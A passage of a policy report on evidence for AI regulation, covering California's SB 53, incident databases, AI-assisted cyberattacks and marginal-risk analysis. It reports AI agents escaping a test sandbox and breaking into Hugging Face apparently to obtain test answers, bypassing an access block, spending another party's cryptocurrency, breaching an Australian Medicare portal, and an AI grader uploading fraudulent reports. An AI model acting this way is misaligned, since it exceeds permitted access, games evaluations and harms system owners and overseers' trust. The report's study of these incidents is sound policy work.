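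According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), amendments narrowed SB 53 to address opponents' concerns. They removed independent audits that would have begun in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. Anthropic supported the bill, while the industry associations Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed it.

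Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for selecting models by size, yet he signed SB 53, which does the same and adds a test of company revenue. Between the two bills, the burden on developers fell much more than the evidence grew, so he seems to have required less evidence for a light rule than for a heavy one. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) quotes him as saying that SB 53 "does a little, not enough".

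### The law's first year

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, warned that officials would have no systematic way to check whether companies complied and would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The first two public allegations against OpenAI under the law fit that prediction, because both came from a private watchdog, the Midas Project. In February 2026, according to Fortune (2026), the watchdog alleged that OpenAI had failed to follow its own safety commitments when it released a coding model that the company rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. In September, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, the watchdog alleged that OpenAI had not published promised risk assessments, including one on loss of control.

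The breach of July 2026 was more serious. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. The models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

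*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the breach fell below the law's reporting threshold. The statute lists four kinds of reportable incident, and three require actual harm: death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. KQED adds that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running, but the statute's exception applies only to deception that occurs in tests designed to bring it out.

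This is an awkward gap in a law meant to gather evidence. Legislators wanted early warning of catastrophe, but they required companies to report most kinds of incident only if they caused death, injury or vast damage. Reporting a near miss takes little effort and can teach officials a lot about the next accident, so there is little reason to require serious harm first. OpenAI disclosed this breach publicly, but a company could have stayed silent about a similar one without breaking the reporting rule.

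Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered the law strong, but by September, Pho reports, he was saying that Newsom should have accepted the original bill. OpenAI also changed its position. It had opposed SB 53, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, but in August it asked the state to add mandatory monitoring of models during training and evaluation, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development, according to Fortune (2026). The request is good evidence that a leading developer can accept such rules, but weaker evidence that they are cheap, since a smaller rival may find them much harder to afford.

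The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had meanwhile begun an investigation, and he subpoenaed OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company in November, alleging that it had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). He also accuses it of making deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

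Bommasani and colleagues noted that where legislators leave gaps, courts fill them with older law, usually after the damage is done. Their example was the Morris worm of 1988, a program that compromised 5–10% of all internet-connected computers within a day. A court convicted its creator under a general computer-fraud statute, but the security flaws remained.

New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as an attempt to ease the evidence dilemma by producing evidence for later policy, but adds that California still needs better evaluation and fuller reporting of serious incidents. The Office of Emergency Services begins its yearly summaries of reported incidents in January 2027, so outsiders cannot yet tell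 how much the state has learned from the law.

### What should count as evidence

The California report drew on an academic dispute about what "evidence-based" policy means. In the 2024 essay *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other academics wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy, the evidence for the risks should meet a high standard.

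By 2025, Bommasani and a somewhat different group had explained more fully what they meant. Standards of evidence differ between fields. Health officials generally want randomised trials or observational data, while economic policymakers also accept forecasts from theory. AI has no settled standard yet, and researchers have few established ways to decide which findings are credible or to combine findings that conflict. The group wants officials to focus on marginal risk. Restricting a chatbot achieves little, for example, if it gives a would-be attacker nothing beyond what a search engine already provides.

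The group also thinks governments should produce evidence instead of waiting for it. It recommends that they encourage testing before release, and that testers disclose who paid them, how much access they had and whether they were free to publish bad results. Large companies should have to tell the public more about their safety practices. After release, officials should track harms, which requires agreed rules on who reports an incident and to whom.

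Another proposal is a legal safe harbour for independent researchers. Researchers often have to get around a model's safeguards to measure how easily someone could misuse it. That breaks most companies' terms of service, and they may be banned or sued. A safe harbour would protect people who test in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly. It would cost the public very little and produce evidence that companies do not control.

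### Why a high standard misses some risks

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell responded to the 2024 essay in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They agree that evidence is indispensable but object to making regulation wait for it, because the available evidence depends on what researchers can see, what they find easy to measure and who pays them.

A policymaker who counts only established findings will neglect harms that companies conceal or that researchers struggle to measure. In February 2023, for instance, Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it, so other researchers could not learn from it. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. A tester can easily spot a model that insults an ethnic group, but not one that subtly associates the group with worse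 jobs.

Unprecedented risks are the hardest case. Casper and colleagues point to the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine successful flights before it broke apart in 1986. If every flight had a one-in-ten chance of disaster, nine safe flights would still happen about 39% of the time (0.9 to the ninth power). A clean record can rule out frequent disasters but is weak evidence against rare ones. However, this arithmetic gives no reason to think that a disaster is likely. Engineers had specific warnings about Challenger, and those warnings should have stopped the launch.

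Casper and colleagues' remedy depends on distinguishing substantive regulation from process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. Process regulation governs how they do it, as when a food company must print nutrition facts on the packet. They argue that a poor understanding of the risks can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner, because process rules improve that understanding.

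They propose 15 objectives for such rules. Governments would set up AI institutes and keep a register of frontier models. Developers would document each model's intended uses, internal and external assessments of its risks, plans to reduce those risks, and its effects after release. They would also document their security measures, use of computing power and procedures for shutting a model down. Regulators would see all of these documents, and the public would see redacted versions. Courts could compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors. The remaining objectives are labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers and incident reporting.

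Casper and colleagues then scored seven jurisdictions against the list as of February 2025. Adding up their scores gives the following totals.

| Jurisdiction | Met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| China | 3 | 7 (1 only proposed) | 5 |
| Brazil | 3 (all only proposed) | 3 (all only proposed) | 9 |
| United States | 1 | 2 (both only proposed) | 12 |
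| Canada | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 14 |

Source: Casper and colleagues

The scores measure which rules exist, not how well they work. China, for example, gets full marks for protecting whistleblowers, but an engineer there might still be unable to report a large company safely. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but the country scores badly because developers cooperate voluntarily. The United States column covers only federal policy. For companies in California, SB 53 has since fully or partly met at least seven of the objectives, including public safety plans, whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

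Critics may object that documentation is expensive, or that it leads to heavier rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that the leading developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that if the documents persuade a democracy to regulate further, that is a proper use of evidence. Their reply about heavier rules is stronger than their reply about cost. They call the danger of needless paperwork "practically negligible" without measuring it, which is less evidence than their opponents would demand for the proposal.

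### How far the two sides agree

The two groups agree on most of what governments should do next. Both want testing before release, more disclosure, outside scrutiny and incident reporting, and both could support most of SB 53. Both also warn that industries have used calls for more research to delay regulation. Bommasani's group applies its high standard of evidence only to highly committal policy, and Casper and colleagues concede that ignorance can justify delaying substantive rules.

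The economic models also favour rules that are easy to repeal and that produce information.

The two groups still disagree about thresholds based only on computing power. Bommasani's group distrusts them because the amount of computing power used in training is a poor guide to danger. Casper and colleagues accept that weakness but defend such thresholds for process rules, where a mistake at worst makes a company fill in unnecessary forms. Bommasani's group also wants research on marginal risk to guide policy, whereas Casper and colleagues think that forecasts of future marginal risk will always be partly speculative. Neither group says exactly where a rule becomes "highly committal" or "substantive". Compulsory testing, for example, is formally a process rule, but it can work as a ban if a developer may not release a model until a regulator approves the results.

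### Precedents for acting early and for restraint

Both sides appeal to history, and those who want early action most often cite tobacco. Researchers had strong evidence by the 1950s that smoking causes lung cancer, including a 1954 study that found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. Manufacturers reached the same conclusion in their own research, but they paid for public campaigns that stressed uncertainty. American cigarette packets carried no warning until 1966, and then only a single mild line. A 1998 settlement cost the companies an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the following 25 years, according to Bommasani and colleagues.

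The tobacco case strongly supports compulsory disclosure, but it doesn't support acting before any harm appears. Smokers were already dying by the 1950s and scientists had counted the deaths, so even a government that insisted on recorded harm could have acted then.

Fossil fuels are a closer match. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute warned that carbon dioxide from fuel could melt ice caps and raise sea levels, long before anyone could observe much damage. It gave a 25% rise in carbon dioxide by 2000 as a realistic estimate. The actual rise was nearer 15%, so carbon dioxide did increase, but more slowly than the report projected. Bommasani and colleagues put the accuracy of later projections by ExxonMobil's scientists at 63% to 83%. However, those scientists were applying well-established physics, and forecasters of AI catastrophe have nothing similar.

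Nuclear power is the best-documented case for restraint. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, Germany shut down more than half of its nuclear capacity and replaced most of it with coal power and imported electricity. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. They concluded that the closures made sense only if policymakers greatly overestimated the danger or the cost of nuclear accidents. Germany misjudged a risk that a real accident had already documented, so requiring evidence of past harm before regulating would not have prevented the closures.

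Genetically modified crops are a better test, because opponents feared health effects that nobody had observed. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences reviewed the research and found no substantiated evidence that the crops on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. Waiting for evidence of harm before restricting the crops would have been right about health, and delaying them may have harmed people. Scientists developed Golden Rice to supply vitamin A, because a lack of it blinds and kills children. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman, two agricultural economists, estimated that about ten years of delay in India led to the loss of 1.4 million years of healthy life. But the anthropologist Glenn Stone attributes much of the delay to the rice's poor yields in breeders' trials, and any estimate of the harm from regulation depends on how soon farmers could otherwise have grown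 the rice.

Both sides cite the early internet to support their position. Advocates of restraint note that in the late 1990s the Clinton administration let private companies lead and avoided new restrictions on online commerce, and that American companies went on to dominate the industry. Bommasani and colleagues see the early internet as a warning. Researchers had called for better security since the 1970s, but designers built the network for a small community of trusted users, and its weaknesses were hard to remove once people depended on it. The two accounts are compatible, because one is about commerce and the other security. Together they suggest that a government can leave a market mostly free and still set a few technical standards early.

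None of these cases shows how often early warnings turn out to be right. Suppose 100 technologies set off early alarms and 20 later did serious harm. A historian could write an accurate book about only the 20 or only the 80, but a reader deciding whether to believe the next alarm would need to know about all 100. Bommasani and colleagues add a further bias by choosing moments when regulation could have changed the outcome. They do caution that AI companies may not behave as tobacco and oil companies did.

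Casper and colleagues ask readers to match three calls for more evidence to their sources, which are a 1965 witness on tobacco, a 1990 sceptic of climate action and members of Congress writing about SB 1047. The quotations are hard to tell apart. The comparison is a fair warning about rhetoric, but people who resist a false alarm also ask for more evidence in the same words.

Steffen Foss Hansen, an environmental scientist, and his colleagues made one of the few attempts at a proper count of false alarms. In 2007 they examined 88 cases in which critics accused governments of regulating a harmless product or activity, and judged the critics right in only four. This suggests that people exaggerate how often precaution targets an imaginary danger. But a case counted as a false alarm only if the risk was not real. German nuclear policy would not count as one, since nuclear accidents do happen,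 yet it could still have caused more deaths than it prevented.

Historical cases are better evidence of how things can go wrong than of how often they do. They show that companies sometimes hide what they know, that early designs can become hard to change, and that the alternative to a feared technology may kill more people than the technology would. A legislator can ask whether each of these patterns applies to AI without deciding whether AI as a whole is more like tobacco or nuclear power.

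### Four positions on where rules should go

Some people want policymakers to deal with documented harms first. Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from California, and several colleagues opposed SB 1047 for its "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks". In 2023 the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, with two co-authors, made a similar case against an open letter on the dangers of future AI, arguing that regulators should address what companies were already doing to workers and the public. This approach has practical advantages, because the victims are identifiable, existing agencies can often act, and officials can later check whether the harm has decreased.

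The main objection to requiring strong evidence is that a catastrophe leaves no record until it is too late to prevent it. Supporters of the requirement can answer that attention is limited, and researchers have tested in experiments whether distant risks distract people from present ones. Supporters can also argue that a government that investigates AI fraud gains staff, legal powers and technical knowledge that it can use against new dangers. This second argument works for dangers that resemble existing harms, such as more capable hacking, but it is less convincing for biological weapons, where skill in investigating fraud would help very little.

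Wiener and Yoshua Bengio, who publicly supported SB 1047, favor acting on severe risks before anyone can prove them. They argue that the harm could be irreversible and that regulators need years to build expertise, while a model's abilities can change within months. In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that estimates of catastrophic risk are not meaningful because there are no past data to calibrate them. If officials may act on such estimates, a frightening enough story could justify any rule.

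Supporters of early action don't have to defend a particular number. They can propose cheap, reversible measures now and use if-then commitments to settle in advance what evidence would trigger stronger ones. The Hugging Face breach has also strengthened their case by providing a real example of loss of control over a model, although it was nowhere near a catastrophe. The objection still holds against permanent bans and long moratoriums.

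In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI will spread through society over decades, as electricity did, and that people will keep control of it. They therefore propose putting most effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. For instance, governments would help hospitals patch their software, and companies that make synthetic DNA would screen their orders. These measures would also help against attackers who don't use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on models would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power in the few companies allowed to build them.

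Critics answer that defences can be slower and more expensive than attacks. A country can patch a server in a day, but it can't develop and distribute a vaccine so quickly. The proposal also depends on a forecast of gradual change, and a sudden jump in capabilities would leave society with unfinished defences. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that resilience is useful under almost any forecast, and they support transparency rules that would give warning if their forecast proved wrong. Both sides can cite the July 2026 intrusion. Hugging Face's own defences stopped it before OpenAI knew its models were responsible, but better containment at OpenAI would have made those defences unnecessary.

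A fourth group wants few new rules, to protect innovation and competitiveness. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, argues for an "innovation principle", under which governments generally let new technologies proceed and deal with problems as they arise. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, would depart from existing regulation only once people understand AI's marginal risks. The US federal government has broadly shared this preference since January 2025. The strongest argument for this position is that the benefits of AI are large, other countries will not wait, and laws against fraud, hacking and negligence already apply to AI.

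Developers hold much of the information about marginal risk, so if governments must understand that risk before they can require disclosure, they may never understand it. Bommasani and colleagues add that a serious safety failure could make American AI less competitive by destroying confidence in it abroad. ITIF's side can reply that fifty different state disclosure laws would be a substantial burden, even though one would be small, and that Bonta relied on existing doctrine to accuse OpenAI of creating a public nuisance. That reply has some force for harms that a court can compensate, but a lawsuit over an accident on the scale that SB 53 describes would come too late for the people killed.

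## Records of harm from AI in use

People who disagree about where AI rules should apply also disagree about how much harm AI has already done, and nobody keeps a complete count. Researchers collect news reports, companies publish some of the misuse they catch, and police and regulators count the cases victims report.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists several uses for records of harm. Engineers can prevent a repeat of an accident, officials can spot a new danger or check whether a safeguard works, and insurers can estimate a risk. An engineer can learn a lot from one well-described case, but an insurer also needs to know how many cases there were and how many people used the product, which AI records rarely include.

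### Who counts what

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases drawn mostly from the news. Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. The editors record public allegations without ruling on whether every claim is true, and they ask people to submit an event even when unsure whether it qualifies. This is a sensible way to find new kinds of harm, but the database's total counts allegations rather than confirmed harms.

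According to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), the editors added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, which brought the numbering to 1,618. Globaia, citing Stanford University's AI Index, gives 362 incidents for 2025 and fewer than 100 a year until 2022. At the May to July rate, the editors would add about 590 incidents in a year, about 60% more than the 2025 figure. They can add an event long after it happened, however, so this doesn't show that harm has risen by the same amount. The totals for past years also keep changing, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025).

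The OECD runs a monitor that finds events in news coverage and sorts them into incidents, where AI has led to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could. An AI system writes the explanation of why each event belongs on the list. One entry from May 2026 concerns fake sensitive images that harmed students in Đồng Nai, Vietnam. The OECD also counts breaches of rights, so a company's unauthorised use of the name and image of Urvashi Rautela, an Indian actress, is an incident. Another entry is Anthropic's warning about existential risk in its share prospectus, which only describes a possible harm. The monitor's total is therefore not the number of times AI has hurt somebody.

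AI companies can detect misuse that reporters can't, because they hold logs of what users asked their models to do. In October 2025, OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks of people misusing its models since early 2024. But each company sees only how its own products are used, and when a criminal runs an open-weight model on a private computer, the model's developer has no logs from which to report the misuse.

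### Fraud, sexual images and mental health crises

In the best-known AI fraud, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million in early 2024 after a video call with fake versions of senior colleagues. The FBI's annual report on internet crime linked AI to more than 22,000 complaints in 2025, with losses of about $893 million, or roughly 4% of the nearly $21 billion that Americans reported losing to internet crime that year. The real share could be higher, since victims often can't tell whether software wrote a letter or cloned a voice. It is also unclear how many of the frauds would have worked without AI. The often-cited figure of $40 billion in American losses by 2027 is a forecast by the consultancy Deloitte.

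The largest documented episode of sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake sexual images of real people, involved Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Over 11 days around New Year 2026, users had it edit photographs of women and children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images to estimate that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in that time, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group's definition of "sexualised" covers more than nudity. Even if the estimate is several times too high, Grok produced sexualised images of a very large number of people.

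The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and gets it removed, identified 3,440 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. Its analysts examine the material themselves, so these figures are better evidence than a count of news stories. They cover only the videos the analysts found, and the number missed is unknown.

American figures on child abuse show that a count of reports can mislead. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which takes reports from technology companies, received 67,000 linked to AI in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Most of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found known abuse images while screening data for training its models. The images were illegal and the reports were proper, but they mostly concerned old photographs, so they are not evidence of a fifteenfold rise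 in AI-made abuse material. The British videos do suggest, however, that the problem is growing fast.

Evidence about chatbots and mental health consists mainly of individual cases. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denies responsibility. Other families have since sued. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares came to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week.

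Those figures measure how many people in distress use a chatbot, not how many it has harmed. About one American adult in twenty has serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many users who do. Some of them may have received good advice. To find out how chatbots affect vulnerable people, researchers would have to compare similar groups who do and don't use chatbots, and follow both over time. The individual cases are still serious enough to justify safeguards, especially those that are easy to add, such as directing a user to a crisis line.

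### Cyberattacks

Hacking is the clearest example of an AI risk that was forecast and then documented. In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years, mostly by improving existing methods. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations. Anthropic said that AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that a few of the attempts succeeded.

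In June 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform cyber attack and defence within months. Software makers issued patches at record rates that summer, but on 22 September *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that this was still true on 3 November, when the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast an "unprecedented rise" in incidents.

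Three weeks later, in NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), the agency's specialists reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. This does not strictly contradict the earlier statements, because AI-assisted attacks can increase without a matching rise in attacks overall. But if the increase began in September, official confirmation came about two months late. In the meantime, someone had broken into the European Commission's systems, reportedly with one of the tools the NCSC later named.

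These tools are "agentic offensive frameworks", designed for authorised security testing, which let AI agents search an organisation's systems for weaknesses and try them one after another. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's specialists found the agents faster and more thorough than human attackers, and cheap to run at scale. But "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything the specialists had seen. The agents were also easy to detect, although later versions may be stealthier. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) adds that some attacks caused downtime and others gave intruders a foothold for further activity.

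People who oppose new rules for AI models can cite the finding that the methods were old. If known defences work, governments may do better to help hospitals and councils install patches. The attackers also relied on cheap open-weight models and illegally resold access, which a rule for new proprietary models would not fully cover. But an attack can do more damage without being novel. A flaw that once went unnoticed for years is much more dangerous if an agent can find it in minutes. The NCSC's annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), draws the same distinction, predicting that AI will change the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks but not the attackers' goals.

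Businesses in Japan sent the national privacy regulator 830 reports of unauthorised access to personal data between 1 and 16 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). They had sent 303 in all of September, and *Double Trouble* (2026), an analysis by the website Nippon.com, puts the spring figure below 200 a month. The daily average therefore rose about fivefold, from 10 reports in September to 52 in the first 16 days of October. In those 16 days, the regulator received two-thirds as many reports as in the entire previous financial year.

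The breaches had exposed the data of a cumulative 260 million people since April. That total is twice Japan's population because the regulator counts a person again for every breach. The figures leave out banks and telecoms companies, so the full total is probably higher.

AI's share of this increase is much less certain. *Double Trouble* attributes many of the attacks to AI tools. News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* gives a plausible mechanism: foreign hackers used to struggle with Japanese and can now have AI translate for them. But the regulator's reported figures count unauthorised access of every kind. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) suggests another factor. If intruders break into one supplier, each of its clients may have to report a breach, so a few attacks can produce many reports. The increase began when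 the NCSC saw AI-assisted attacks rising elsewhere, so AI probably explains some of it, but nobody has measured the share.

On 5 December, the FBI warned that attackers had been using AI against critical infrastructure sectors around the world, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. Its notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (FBI, 2026), uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, as a presidential order requires. The FBI named no victims or culprits, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026). The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, said only that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

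In November, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) forecast such attacks on Britain's infrastructure within two years. The FBI's warning does not prove that this forecast has come true, because the warning covers other countries and "targeting" includes failed attempts, but it does suggest that two years was a cautious estimate. The record may already be out of date again, since the agency followed the forecast in December with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

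### OpenAI's own agents

People chose the targets in the attacks described so far, but OpenAI has also disclosed cases in which its own agents entered systems without being told to. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, the company set out a voluntary reporting scheme in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and published six reports in September. The total had reached 19 by 16 October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The incidents date from January to 6 October, but most happened in May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them months later.

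In one incident, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website after bypassing an access block. Its written reasoning included repeated doubts about whether this was ethical. In another, a model found someone else's cryptocurrency wallet, reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned" and spent some of them to finish its task. In the October incident, an AI grader (a model that marks other models' work) tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. OpenAI says it has since stopped models from reaching the live internet during training and evaluation.

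The best-documented case is the breach of an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from one agency, turned to the Medicare portal, and broke in. It read parts of the server's internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

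OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions" of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed an Australian inbox for public tip-offs. Staff there checked the inbox once a day and read the message about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard of it nine days after the email arrived. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) puts the delay between breach and notification at 84 days. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating first, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

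About eight of those twelve weeks passed before OpenAI had documented the breach, which was discovered only because the Hugging Face incident had prompted a review. A law that sets a reporting deadline from the day a company discovers an incident could therefore have removed about four weeks of the delay. To shorten the first eight weeks, a government would have to require monitoring of agents while they run. Australia has since set up a taskforce and is preparing legislation.

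The damage in these incidents was small, and OpenAI's researchers had often removed safeguards that its customers' models would have. These cases are still stronger evidence than a laboratory test because they involved real systems with real owners. Martin reported in September that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta had also reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords.

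### How the records can mislead policymakers

| Record | Recent figure | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 148 incidents added, May–July 2026 | Public allegations of harm or near harm | Harm that nobody has made public |
| Japan's privacy regulator | 830 reports, 1–16 October 2026 | Unauthorised access that businesses report | Finance and telecoms; whether attackers used AI |
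| OpenAI's disclosures | 19 incidents, January–October 2026 | Cases that the company found and chose to publish | Undetected cases; other developers |
| FBI warning | No total | Victims' reports and FBI investigations | Names of victims and culprits |

Sources: Atherton; Xinhua; Forlini; FBI

Hardly any of these records show how much the AI was used, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of harm. Aviation has such a rate. Deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database. Nobody publishes an equivalent for AI. Suppose a chatbot is involved in 100 incidents among 100 million users one year and 300 among 600 million the next. The count has tripled, but the risk to each user has halved. Because AI use has been growing quickly, raw counts tend to exaggerate how fast AI is becoming more dangerous and to push policymakers towards stricter rules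 for popular products. They can also hide a high risk in a product that few people use, such as a specialised medical tool.

An incident rate can mislead even when its denominator is correct. Nineteen incidents in billions of runs is a minute rate, but many of those runs may have given the agent no opportunity to reach an outside system, and reviewers may have missed other cases.

Companies also choose much of what the public learns, which directs enforcement at the more open ones. OpenAI is answering to the Australian government, although its 19 published cases don't show that its agents behave worse than those of a company that publishes nothing. If developers are investigated only when they disclose problems, they will learn to stay silent. Selective disclosure also makes rules too lenient on harms that only insiders can see, including accidents with unreleased models. Compulsory reporting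 corrects both problems, provided it covers near misses, which California's law mostly doesn't.

Firms that sell security products have some incentive to overstate the threat of AI attacks, because fear of those attacks brings them customers. This is a reason to give more weight to agencies such as the NCSC, which have less commercial interest in the threat.

It can be hard to tell what AI contributed to a crime, even when investigators know a lot about it. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism's account of Binance's investigation, the thieves prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post that the tool belonged to Binance and was the only new element, and that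 the other steps needed no AI.

A database editor could reasonably list the whole $6.3 billion as harm involving AI. An economist estimating what AI added would need to judge whether the thieves would have succeeded without the tool, and might attribute almost none of the loss to AI. The choice also affects policy. If AI made the attackers more capable, there is a case for restricting what strangers can use models to do. If the victim gave its own tool too much access, the remedy is to limit what companies let their AI systems do. The FBI's December notice recommends the second approach, advising that a tool that reads outside material should not be able to make payments without human approval.

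When people attribute too much to AI, governments write special AI rules for problems that ordinary security would solve. People can also attribute too little to AI, because investigators recognise AI attacks partly by their speed and partly by traces such as a tool's name in network traffic. An attacker who works slowly and renames the tool may never appear in the figures. The Japanese reports and the NCSC's observations are therefore more useful together, since the reports show that breaches rose and the observations show that attackers were using AI.

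Some harms do not look like incidents. Simon Mylius, who studies AI incidents, told TIME that losses of privacy, erosion of rights and disinformation are less obvious case by case but "add up to quite significant harms overall". Incident counts draw attention away from these harms and towards sudden, visible events with an identifiable victim.

Catastrophes that have not happened leave no record either, so a government that relies on records will spend too little on preventing them. The four years without an AI catastrophe since ChatGPT appeared are weak evidence that the danger is small, as were the nine safe flights before the Challenger disaster.

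Near misses are the closest thing to a record of such events. The Medicare breach hurt nobody, as far as OpenAI could tell, but it showed that an agent given a harmless research task could break into an official server to complete it. For biological weapons, regulators still rely mainly on laboratory tests.

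## Tests of dangers that have not yet caused harm

A test can show that an AI model correctly answers difficult questions about viruses. Whether this puts anyone in danger depends on how much the model adds to what people who might misuse the answers could already do. Much of the dispute about AI and biological weapons is about the size of that difference.

### Marginal risk

AI's marginal risk is the danger it adds beyond that of existing tools. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a way to assess it in their 2024 paper on open-weight models, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An analyst first identifies the threat, including who would attack and how. The analyst then works out how often such attacks succeed with existing tools and how many of them existing defences stop. The last step is to estimate how much risk AI adds and how hard it would be to defend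 against that added risk.

In an invented example, criminals send fake emails to a bank's staff and steal 20 passwords a week. The bank also asks for a code from the employee's phone, which stops 95% of the attempted break-ins, so one a week succeeds. When a chatbot writes the emails, the criminals steal 60 passwords a week and three break-ins succeed. The marginal risk from the chatbot is two break-ins a week, although a newspaper could truthfully report that AI had helped to steal 60 passwords. If physical security keys would stop nearly all the break-ins and cost less than the damage the break-ins cause, the bank should buy the keys, and a government would gain little by restricting the chatbot.

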